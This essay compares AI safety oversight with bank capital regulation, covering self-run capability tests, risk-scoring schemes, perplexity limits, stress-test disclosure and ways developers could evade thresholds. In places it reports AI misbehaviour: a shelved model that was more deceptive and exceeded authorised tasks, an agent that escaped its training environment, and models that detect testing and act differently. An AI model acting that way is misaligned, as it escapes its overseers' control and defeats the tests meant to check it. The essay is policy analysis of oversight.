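Deciding which safeguards a test result calls for can take a lot of judgement. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution.

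### The developer as its own examiner

Even a bank with an internal model has to use the Basel Committee's formula and get a supervisor's approval. AI developers have more freedom, since they set the threshold, design and run the test, interpret the result and decide which safeguards are enough.

The frameworks leave many of these choices open. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, points out that OpenAI's document does not discuss the details of its capability tests. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Two honest testers could easily disagree about whether a model had reached that threshold.

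The result of even a simple pass-or-fail test depends on choices the tester makes. Suppose a model can break into a test network on 20% of its attempts. If the tester gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success, its success rate rises to 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With a threshold of 50%, the model counts as safe if it gets one attempt and dangerous if it gets ten. Better tools, longer time limits and more skilful instructions also raise the score, so a developer can get a lower score without falsifying anything by putting less effort into the test.

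Still, developers have one reason for candour that banks lacked: they like to advertise what their models can do. Much of the skill that makes a model good at writing software also makes it good at finding flaws in software, so customers and regulators would notice if a company claimed to have the world's best programming model but reported poor results on hacking. In Germany, the interest rates that banks charged revealed risks that their risk models understated, and a developer's marketing could similarly reveal capabilities that its test results understated. This works much less well for biological weapons, since no customer pays for that ability.

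### Mehta's scheme, step by step

Mehta tries to replace some of this discretion with three scores that determine how strict the controls must be. The scheme applies to models that developers use inside their own companies. These are often more capable than the models they sell, and current laws barely cover them.

Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

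$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

C is training compute. A is autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is reach, the share of users and other systems that the model could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model. A and R are estimates, so each has a range, which is wider if the developer has disclosed little.

Mehta's example is an imaginary research agent that about 400 of a developer's staff use:

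| Factor | Best estimate | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | none | The developer disclosed it |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55–0.85 | Many tools and long tasks, but no right to deploy code on its own |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10–0.25 | Internal use only, but its code feeds into systems that serve customers |

The best estimates give

$$3 \times 10^{26} \times 0.70 \times 0.15 = 3.15 \times 10^{25}$$

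The scheme uses the top of each range instead, to make secrecy expensive:

$$3 \times 10^{26} \times 0.85 \times 0.25 \approx 6.4 \times 10^{25}$$

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the model falls into it only because of the wide ranges.

The second score counts the hours red teams have spent attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Each hour counts for less if the tester depends on the developer or has limited access to the model.

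| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The top tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the developer is 412 short. It could make these up with 1,030 more hours from the government institute at its present level of access, or with 412 if it gave the institute full access to the model's internals. This is attractive because it rewards developers for giving outsiders more access. The developer could also use about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, though Mehta would discount hours spent repeating attacks that others had already tried.

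The third score, alignment robustness, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks. The example model gets 0.62, below the top tier's minimum of 0.75. It refuses harmful requests reliably in short exchanges but less reliably on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

If all three scores breached the threshold, the developer would have to restrict the model's network access, block it from writing code into customer-facing systems until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for another outside evaluation.

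### Six hundredths of a point

These controls would be a serious burden, so the developer would look for the weakest number in the calculation. Compute is hard to dispute. Lowering the top of the autonomy range doesn't help enough by itself, because even at the best estimate of 0.70 the model stays in the top tier. Reach is more promising. If the developer persuades the assessor that the top of the range should be 0.19 instead of 0.25, the score becomes

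$$3 \times 10^{26} \times 0.85 \times 0.19 \approx 4.8 \times 10^{25}$$

and the model leaves the top tier. Anything below about 0.196 would do. The developer would still be defending a figure above the best estimate of 0.15, and the dispute would turn on how many customer-facing systems really depend on the agent's code. A competent engineer could argue either side. The cut of 24% is about as large as the one German banks made to their default estimates when capital depended on them.

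A developer that avoids the top tier might also avoid any minimum for red-team hours and robustness, because Mehta's example gives those minimums only for that tier.

Mehta says the scheme's most structurally important weakness is that developers could game it, and borrows the remedies from Basel III. Any trained assessor would use a standard table to look up the values of autonomy and reach. Developers would publish their own score alongside the one from the table, so that everyone could see the gap. Outside auditors would have the right to check the values, and developers would face penalties for false reports.

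The table would have to be binding to work. Suppose it set reach at 0.25 for every agent whose code feeds into customer-facing systems, but regulators copied the Basel output floor and let developers report as little as 72.5% of the standard score. The model could then report a score of 4.6 × 10²⁵, which would still be below the line. A percentage floor works for banks because each unit of risk-weighted assets adds to the capital requirement. It works much less well with tiers, where a small reduction near the line removes a whole set of duties.

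Another problem, which no audit of one developer would reveal, is that Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry leader. If the most widely deployed model doubled its reach, the example model's upper bound would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 and its score to 3.2 × 10²⁵, even though the example model had not changed. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, but if every developer's models became twice as autonomous, the autonomy factor would not rise. This also weakens Mehta's index for detecting a surge in capabilities, which relies mainly on growth in these scores. The index also includes benchmark results and threshold crossings, and it would have to depend mostly on those to detect a surge. An absolute scale for both factors would be better.

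The paper acknowledges much of this and presents the tiers and weights as illustrative. The scheme assumes that large developers will comply, and relies on other instruments, such as export controls, for those that refuse. Mehta also worries that a government could misuse the reporting system to spy on developers or punish those that are out of political favour, and proposes limiting how the data can be used and requiring legislators to renew the scheme periodically.

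### Should developers hold money against misalignment?

A proposal from July 2026 takes the banking analogy literally. Developers would hold financial capital in proportion to the risk of misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reserve would be a percentage of the revenue from selling the model's output:

- 1 to 3% for a specialised model whose outputs software can mostly prove correct
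- 5 to 10% for a general model that has passed standard tests and outside red-teaming
- 20 to 35% or more for a highly capable, autonomous model whose reasoning nobody can verify

The idea is that investors would mark down a company with a large reserve, so its managers would want safer models. The reserve would give them this incentive before an accident, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards.

The incentive may be smaller than it looks. Suppose a developer sells $40 billion of output a year. It must hold $12 billion in reserve at 30% and $4 billion at 10%, so moving to the lower tier frees $8 billion. But the developer can invest its reserve in safe bonds, so holding the extra $8 billion costs only the difference between the return its investors expect and the return on the bonds. If those are 14% and 4%, the cost is $0.8 billion a year, about one week's revenue. A developer that feared losing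 customers during a month of extra testing might well prefer to hold the larger reserve.

Revenue is also a poor measure of exposure. A model earns nothing from customers if its developer uses it only for internal research or gives away its weights, so it would need no reserve, however dangerous it was. The tiers depend on tests and on the share of outputs that software can prove correct. A developer could raise that share by counting many easy sums, and most of what people ask a model to do, such as giving advice or planning a project, involves nothing precise to prove.

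The more basic problem is that harm from AI mostly falls on people other than the developer. A loan default reduces the bank's equity, but when someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer's equity is unaffected unless a court or statute makes the developer pay. Capital rules for AI would therefore need liability rules first. A reserve would then usefully ensure that a developer could pay for moderate accidents. However, nobody has the data to set the reserve percentages, and the proposal itself acknowledges that the risks to human survival matter more than the financial ones.

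### Limits set by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wanted a shared measure that would need fewer judgements, and suggested perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward eight days earlier.

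Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Before each token, the model assigns probabilities to all the tokens that might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the one that did come next, then over n tokens

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures are better. Pachocki puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says that models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

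People only added these landmarks to the scale afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator choosing a limit in advance would therefore be guessing which abilities it would prevent.

Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan shows how far loss and ability can diverge, using a capability index that Anthropic compiles itself.

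| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The same problem arises with Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

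Kaplan also argues that the number is easy to game, because it depends on how a developer organises training and formats the test. A developer near the limit could leave certain kinds of code out of pretraining and teach them in a later stage, which would make the measured loss look worse without making the finished model less capable. Developers under a perplexity limit would understate their models' capabilities, much as banks understated their risks. Kaplan works for Anthropic, a rival with its own commercial interests, but the objection doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, since OpenAI's own loss figures show GPT-4o and o3 almost level.

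Kaplan would use several measures together, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. As with the ratios in Basel III, this works only if the measures fail in different ways. Measuring the ability to evade monitoring seems the most useful addition, because that ability directly affects whether anyone can trust the other results.

The OpenAI proposal also lacks most of what made Basel I a standard. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Leaving out the limit is forgivable, because the Basel Committee settled on its 8% figure last. It matters more that no one is named to check compliance, since every member of the Committee in 1988 already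 had supervisors who could enter a bank and examine its books.

### No balance sheet to audit

An examiner at an AI company would find no equivalent of a bank's books. A bank that hides a bad loan has to falsify other entries to match, but a capability score doesn't have to match any other record. The examiner can usefully repeat the test, but still has to trust that it measures the danger.

Trust in capability tests is getting harder to justify. The evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A test can locate the limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. Once models can do a day's skilled work, testers have to write longer tasks and pay experts to attempt them to find out how hard they are. The tests therefore become slower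 and more expensive while new models arrive faster.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so a good result may not hold in ordinary use.

Rare failures are difficult to find even if a model behaves the same in deployment as in testing. If a model behaves safely in all 3,000 test runs, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times daily.

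Outside evaluators may also be unable to publish the evidence for their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusually good access to the company. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret even the full evidence.

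Such an assessment can still be useful if it is secret, since bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential. But examiners work for the public and can compel a bank to answer, whereas METR was there by invitation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. This would bring their access closer to that of bank examiners, but would not give them similar legal powers.

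A regulator also can't check developers' estimates against actual catastrophes, the way researchers checked German banks' estimates against defaults. Suppose ten developers each put the chance of a catastrophe from their models at 1% a year. If they are right, there is a 37% chance that a decade passes without one. If the true figure is 2%, the chance is still 13%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore give a regulator very little evidence about whether the developers had been honest.

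A regulator could, however, test developers on predictions that can be checked sooner, by requiring them to forecast how a model will score before an outside institute tests it. A company that always underestimated dangerous abilities would soon have a record of doing so, much like a trading desk whose losses keep exceeding its estimates.

### A release that OpenAI held back

Internal standards do sometimes restrain the company that wrote them. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the release in late September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

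OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. Constantin reports that the company said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

These decisions are evidence against the cynical view that developers always find a way to pass their own tests. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of results that few outsiders would have seen. It is less clear how much this evidence shows. The standard concerned behaviour, not a capability threshold, and unreliable behaviour also annoys paying customers, so safety and profit partly favoured the same decision. OpenAI also returned to the market in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. Finally, outsiders hear about the releases a company stops but not the borderline results it decides to accept.

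In the banking studies, banks shaded their estimates most when they were short of capital, which suggests that a developer's standards are most likely to slip when it is short of money or falling behind. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, so the company at least acknowledges that a rival's progress can affect what a company is willing to promise. To find out whether internal standards hold, a regulator should study a developer's decisions in a bad year.

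### When the tested can see the test

The US Federal Reserve also runs an annual stress test of large banks, using its own models to estimate how much each would lose in a severe recession. The more a bank's capital ratio falls in the test, the bigger the buffer it must hold above the minimum. Because the Federal Reserve chooses the models, a bank can't pick one that understates its losses. For years the Federal Reserve also kept important details of the models secret so that banks could not tailor their balance sheets to them.

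The banks objected that the models were opaque and produced capital requirements that jumped from year to year and were sometimes unfair. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would change the test, and banking groups sued it the same month. Hintze (2026) credits the lawsuit with prompting the proposals that followed, which the largest banks had long wanted. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models, its scenario design, and the draft 2026 scenarios. The final scenarios in February were substantially similar to the drafts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026).

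On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board voted six to one to make the change permanent (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The board will invite comments each year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results.

The averaging should make requirements steadier. If a bank's results in three successive years are X₁, X₂ and X₃, its averaged requirement changes in the third year by

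$$\frac{X_3 + X_2}{2} - \frac{X_2 + X_1}{2} = \frac{X_3 - X_1}{2}$$

Without averaging, it would change by X₃ − X₂. If the results vary independently from year to year, the typical change with averaging is half as large, which matches the Federal Reserve's estimate of about 50%. But averaging also means that when a bank suddenly takes more risk, only half the effect appears in the first year.

There is a serious case for openness, because a secret model can be wrong for years without outsiders noticing. One governor's statement for the Federal Reserve (2025) argued that public feedback would improve the models and give people confidence that the test was fair. But Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, said they would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks' resilience, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn.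 Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official quoted in the same article, thinks the test has become too hollow to set capital requirements and that supervisors should use it flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

A bank that knows the stress-test model can buy assets whose losses the model underestimates. Other banks can read the same document and buy the same assets, so one error in the model becomes a weakness in the whole system. It is too early to say how often this will happen. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any test since 2020. Banks exploiting the model could explain the smaller fall, but so could safer banks or a different scenario, and the board had already decided to leave the buffers unchanged.

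Disclosure would damage AI tests more than bank tests. A bank that wants a better result has to buy and sell real assets, which takes time and money and may make it safer. But a developer that has seen the questions can train its model, at little expense, to refuse or fail just those questions while leaving the dangerous ability intact. Published questions may also end up in a model's training data by accident.

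Governments could separate what they publish from what they keep secret more carefully than the Federal Reserve has. They could publish the kinds of ability they test, the scoring rules, the thresholds and old questions, and keep the current questions secret. They could also require a developer to register a digital fingerprint of a model's weights before the test, so that it could not alter the model undetected between the test and the release. A developer blocked from releasing a model because of secret questions would probably sue, as the banks did, and the government would need an independent expert who could inspect the questions on the court's behalf.

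## How did banks move risk outside the rules, and how could AI developers?

A bank can lower its capital requirement without misstating a loan's risk by rearranging the loan so that a more lenient rule applies. This is regulatory arbitrage if the requirement falls by more than the underlying risk does. Banks have done this in four main ways, and each has a counterpart in AI.

| Method | Banking case | Counterpart in AI | Seen in AI by December 2026? |
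|---|---|---|---|
| Stop just short of a line | Credit lines lasting 364 days | A training run kept just under a compute threshold | Possible, but no public case |
| Move the asset and keep the risk | Off-balance-sheet companies that banks guaranteed | A powerful model that its developer uses but never releases | Yes, mainly for other reasons |
| Buy a lower weight | Default insurance from AIG | A small model trained on a larger one's outputs, or ability added after training | Yes, mainly for other reasons |
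| Move to a lighter regime | Lending abroad or through non-banks | Development in, or release from, a country with lighter rules | Models cross borders freely, but no developer is known to have moved to escape safety rules |

### One day short of a year

Companies often pay a bank for a credit line, which is a promise to lend up to a set amount on request. The bank has lent nothing yet, but companies tend to draw on their lines when they are in trouble. Basel I therefore required capital for the unused part of a line, but only if the line ran for more than a year. The bank multiplied the unused amount by a conversion factor of 50% and then by the borrower's risk weight. For an unused line of 100 to a company, the requirement was

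$$100 \times 50\% \times 100\% \times 8\% = 4$$

For a line of a year or less the conversion factor was zero, so the bank needed no capital.

Banks responded by selling 364-day credit lines. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital*, found little sign of these in American loan data before the early 1990s. They became common soon after Basel I and declined sharply after the Basel Committee finished Basel II, which ended most of the exemption. Treasury & Risk's *A Little Basel Changes the Taste* (2005) reported that banks sold the credit lines as loss leaders to attract large corporate customers.

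After Basel I, fees on short lines also fell relative to fees on longer ones, then rose again around Basel II. Fees on lines of one to two years, which got no special treatment, showed no similar pattern, so the capital rule is the most likely cause. Plosser and Santos estimate from the fees banks gave up that a bank would pay at least 5 cents to reduce its required capital by a dollar. In the version published in 2024, they report that the rule affected lending most at banks with less capital.

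Basel II narrowed the exemption. Under the standardised approach, most short-term credit lines got a conversion factor of 20%, but the factor stayed at zero if the bank could cancel the line at any time without notice. A bank could still get the zero factor by writing a cancellation clause into a good customer's contract, even if it would never cancel the line.

An AI developer could similarly plan a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations to stay under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. There is no public evidence that anyone has. A single model below the threshold is only weak evidence of avoidance. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a shortage of chips is enough to explain why it didn't use more. A cluster of models just below the threshold, with few just above it, would be stronger evidence. But such a cluster would be hard to see, because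 only a few hundred models are near the EU's thresholds and developers' estimates may be off by 30%.

The leading developers also have little reason to stay under the 10²⁵ threshold. They would avoid some testing and paperwork but give up most of the compute that makes their models competitive. A second-tier company has more reason to stay under if its next model would only just cross the threshold.

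### Off the balance sheet

Before the 2007–09 crisis, many large banks ran conduits, which were separate companies that held loans and securities. A conduit bought assets that lasted three to five years and paid for them by borrowing for 30 days or less, mostly from money market funds. It therefore had to keep borrowing to repay its earlier lenders. Lenders accepted this arrangement because the bank behind the conduit guaranteed repayment.

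The amount of capital the bank needed depended on the wording of the guarantee. A "credit guarantee" required the bank to pay whatever happened to the assets, so regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned them. A "liquidity guarantee" required it to pay only if the assets were not in default. American regulators treated this as cover for a temporary shortage of cash and for years required no capital against it. Banks then defined default so that the conduit's debts almost always fell due before its assets met the definition. A lender who saw trouble coming could therefore refuse to renew its loan and collect from the bank.

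Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) found in *Securitization without risk transfer* that conduits' short-term borrowing grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. By then, American banks needed a tenth of the normal capital to back a liquidity guarantee, so $100 of corporate loans required $8 of capital on the balance sheet but only $0.80 in a conduit.

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the premium that conduits paid to borrow overnight rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December lenders had withdrawn more than a third of their money from the conduits, and the banks had to honour their guarantees.

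The banks bore nearly all the losses. Only 2.5% of the conduits' debt had defaulted by the end of 2008, and every lender with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. Acharya and colleagues estimate that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion. The range assumes that the assets lost 5 to 15% of their value, so the size of the losses is much less certain than who bore them. Some banks' conduits had borrowed more than the bank's core capital. Citigroup's had borrowed $93 billion against core capital of $91 billion, and those of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had borrowed $69 billion against $31 billion.

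There could have been an innocent reason for conduits, such as spreading risk among investors, but the guarantees kept the risk with the banks. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets also made more use of liquidity guarantees. They made no more use of the kinds that saved no capital. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the saving, banks sponsored no conduits at all. (Spanish banks got into serious trouble anyway, by lending too much on property at home.)

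American regulators had a chance to close the gap in time. After the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar companies, collapsed in 2001, accounting standard-setters told banks to include conduits in their accounts. But in July 2004 the bank regulators let banks permanently leave the conduits' assets out of the risk-weighted total, in return for the 10% charge on guarantees. The conduits had stopped growing during the review, but then their growth resumed.

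Similarly, a developer that uses a model but never releases it still runs the risk, but Mehta points out that much of the rulebook applies only to products. The EU AI Act imposes some duties while a company is developing a model for sale, but it largely exempts a tool that the company never means to sell. California's law goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

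Developers already use unreleased models in their own research. They have good commercial reasons to, such as finding faults before customers do, and nothing suggests that they do it mainly to avoid the rules. But each extra duty that begins at release gives them more reason to delay release and keep using the model internally. Models can also be dangerous before release, as with the agent that escaped from OpenAI's closed training environment in September 2026.

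Mehta's own risk score has a similar weakness. Reach is one of its factors, so a very capable model confined to a test environment scores near zero, even though an engineer can connect it to other systems in an afternoon. Mehta would therefore set a minimum reach value for highly capable models and recalculate the score whenever a model's connections change.

### A lower weight for a fee

A credit default swap is a kind of insurance on loans. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers losses if the borrowers default. Under Basel I, a bank that bought this protection from another bank could apply the 20% risk weight for banks to a corporate loan, instead of the 100% weight for companies. The American insurer AIG sold such protection through Banque AIG, a European bank it owned.

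*Regulatory Capital Transactions*, an internal AIG memo (Habayeb, 2008), put the business at $379 billion at the end of 2007. Most customers were European banks. AIG covered only losses above a threshold, which averaged 24.7% of the loans in each corporate pool, while the historical loss rate was 0.01%.

Suppose a bank buys this cover for corporate loans of 100, and its regulator applies the usual weight to the part that it keeps:

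| | Amount | Risk weight | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 100% | 8.0 |
| First losses, kept by the bank | 24.7 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Losses beyond that, covered by AIG | 75.3 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Total with protection | 100 | | 3.2 |

The bank's requirement falls by 60%, although it still bears every loss that it is at all likely to suffer.

AIG based its fee on how badly the customer needed capital relief. Hypo Real Estate, a German bank that needed it badly, agreed in December 2007 to pay 0.30% a year. If the loans had a risk weight of 100%, each $100 of cover saved $6.40 of capital and cost $0.30 a year, or 4.7 cents per dollar of capital saved. This is close to the 5 cents that Plosser and Santos inferred from credit lines, but one deal with a bank under pressure can't confirm their estimate.

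Habayeb argues that the customers wanted capital relief and did not care about the insurance. AIG had an interest in this argument, because it helped the company value the swaps without using market prices, which had moved sharply against sellers of protection. But the customers' behaviour supports the memo. Basel II took effect in Europe in January 2008 and reduced the capital needed for the safest layer of a pool. In the next two months banks cancelled $54 billion of the swaps. Banks that feared defaults would have kept them, because similar protection had become much more expensive.

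The arrangement created a new danger because all these banks depended on AIG. In September 2008 AIG nearly failed because of other swaps, on American mortgage securities. If the US government had let it fail, the European banks would have all lost their capital relief at once, during a panic. A congressional panel estimated that the rescue spared them from raising up to $16 billion, according to The Royal Gazette's *AIG rescue spared banks from $16b raise*. Danske Bank disputed the panel's estimate of $2.1 billion for its share, putting its relief at about $770 million, and said it would have met its requirements without AIG.

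Banks now use synthetic risk transfers, in which investors such as credit funds agree to cover part of the losses on a pool of loans. The investors usually cover the early losses and put up cash in advance, so these deals transfer more real risk than AIG's swaps did. But Hernández de Cos warns that the investors may depend on banks for funding. Suppose a fund covers the first $8 of losses on $100 of loans, using $3 of its own money and $5 borrowed from a second bank. If the loans lose $8, the first bank is protected, but the fund loses its $3 and the second bank loses $5, so most of the risk has stayed in the banking system.

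An AI developer can get a lower compute figure through distillation. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including a trillion written by a larger model with 400 billion parameters. Training takes 6 × 70 billion × 5 trillion operations, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Generating the text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 0.8 × 10²⁴. The total of 2.9 × 10²⁴ is well under the EU's threshold, even if the larger model took 2 × 10²⁶ to train. The smaller model won't match the larger one at everything, but it may come close on the tasks the text covers.

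Distillation is now the subject of a diplomatic dispute between the United States and China. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

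None of this shows that anyone distilled a model to avoid a compute threshold. The accused companies simply wanted to catch up. But distillation would also work for avoiding a threshold, and the original model's safeguards do not automatically pass to the new one. AIG agreed to let banks rely on its credit rating and was paid a fee, whereas a developer may not know that a rival is copying its model's abilities.

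Better tools and more time on each task also make an AI system more capable without raising its training compute figure. All the leading developers provide them because customers want more capable products. A regulator therefore needs to test the finished system and repeat the tests when it changes.

### Across the border and outside the banks

Banks can also take their business to places with lighter rules. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) studied how banks from 26 countries changed their claims (lending and investment) on 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. Money tended to flow from countries with strict regulation to those with less. Other things equal, claims on the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities grew 2.25 percentage points a year faster than claims on the country with the most, which is a large effect given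 that the average growth rate was 2.89%.

This is a correlation, and countries may change their rules in response to the money. Houston and colleagues tested for this in several ways, and the pattern held. It is less clear what the banks were escaping. Supervisors judge an international bank by its combined accounts, so a loan does not escape the home country's capital rules just because a foreign subsidiary makes it. A bank can more easily use a subsidiary to avoid limits on its activities or to exploit weak supervision of the subsidiary.

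Light rules were also not enough to attract money, because banks wanted reliable courts as well as lenient supervisors, and few countries offer both. The effect of light rules was much stronger in rich countries with secure property rights and good protection for lenders. Creditors' rights that were one standard deviation stronger went with inflows that grew 6 points a year faster, while bank accounts that were one standard deviation more transparent went with inflows that grew only 1.2 points more slowly.

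AIG's choice of location fits this pattern. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the company built a major business in a product that American law had left largely unregulated, put much of that business in London, and chose a weak federal supervisor in the United States.

Business can also move from banks to funds and other non-banks in the same country. Hernández de Cos cites evidence that when tighter rules lead banks to lend less, non-banks fill at least part of the gap. But in a crisis, non-banks cut their lending to companies by substantially more than banks do. They also borrow from banks. Some hedge funds have borrowed as much as the market value of their collateral or more, which leaves the bank with no extra collateral to absorb a fall in prices.

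No AI developer is known to have moved abroad to avoid safety rules. Moving would do little to avoid the EU's rules, which apply to anyone who supplies a model there. Foreign models with published weights are a bigger gap in the rules. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American model with published weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October.

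These gaps limit what a national rule can achieve. If a government made its own developers put strong safeguards on a new closed model, people could download a foreign model of similar general ability about three months later, and one of similar hacking ability a few months after that. Software companies can use the delay to fix flaws that the closed model finds, but it is much too short for slower defences, such as stockpiling vaccines. The figures come from averages over many tests, so the gap for a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter.

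### Chips are easier to control than copies

Banks can move money in seconds, but a data centre takes a long time to build and uses as much electricity as a town. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. A government that can get information from a few such companies and the large cloud providers can learn who can train a frontier model. Bank supervisors had no comparable source of information, because any company could set up a conduit with a lawyer's help.

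The advantage shrinks quickly for smaller runs. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. Training the distilled model in the example above would take about 680. An inspector is unlikely to miss 32,000 chips but could easily miss 680. Running a model that somebody else has published takes even fewer.

Controlling chips works best against a developer that splits or hides a very large training run. It also helps against relocation, because a company can't quickly move tens of thousands of chips to a country with looser rules. It does little to stop distillation, and nothing to limit how a developer internally uses chips it already reports.

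### Some of it is harmless

Regulators don't need to stop every such move. Banks bought AIG's swaps partly to get around a mistake in Basel I, which required capital for a layer of loans that was extremely unlikely to lose money. Basel II reduced that requirement. The 364-day line made credit cheaper for thousands of companies, and the non-banks that replace bank lending may be better able to bear a loss if they borrow less and nobody can demand their money back overnight.

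Banks' moves across borders can also do good. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Taboada 2015) describes research by Taboada and Andrew Karolyi on how differences in regulation affect foreign takeovers of banks. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than those governing the banks they bought, and share prices suggested that investors welcomed these deals. A well-supervised owner may improve a badly supervised bank. Karolyi concludes that not all forms of regulatory arbitrage may be a cause for concern. Share prices are limited evidence for this, since shareholders can gain from risks that fall on taxpayers.

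Much of the shifting in AI is also benign. Distillation makes useful models small enough to run on a laptop. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid the EU's duties may make a less dangerous one, which is what legislators wanted. Using a model internally for a few months before selling it is good practice, and a rule that made this as burdensome as a public release might lead companies to test less.

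A regulator can separate these cases by asking who would bear the loss if the model or the loan turned out badly. The conduits fail this test because the guarantees left the banks with the losses and almost no capital to cover them. A distilled model that can break into hospital computers also fails, regardless of its compute figure, while one that translates recipes passes.

### How bank regulators closed the gaps

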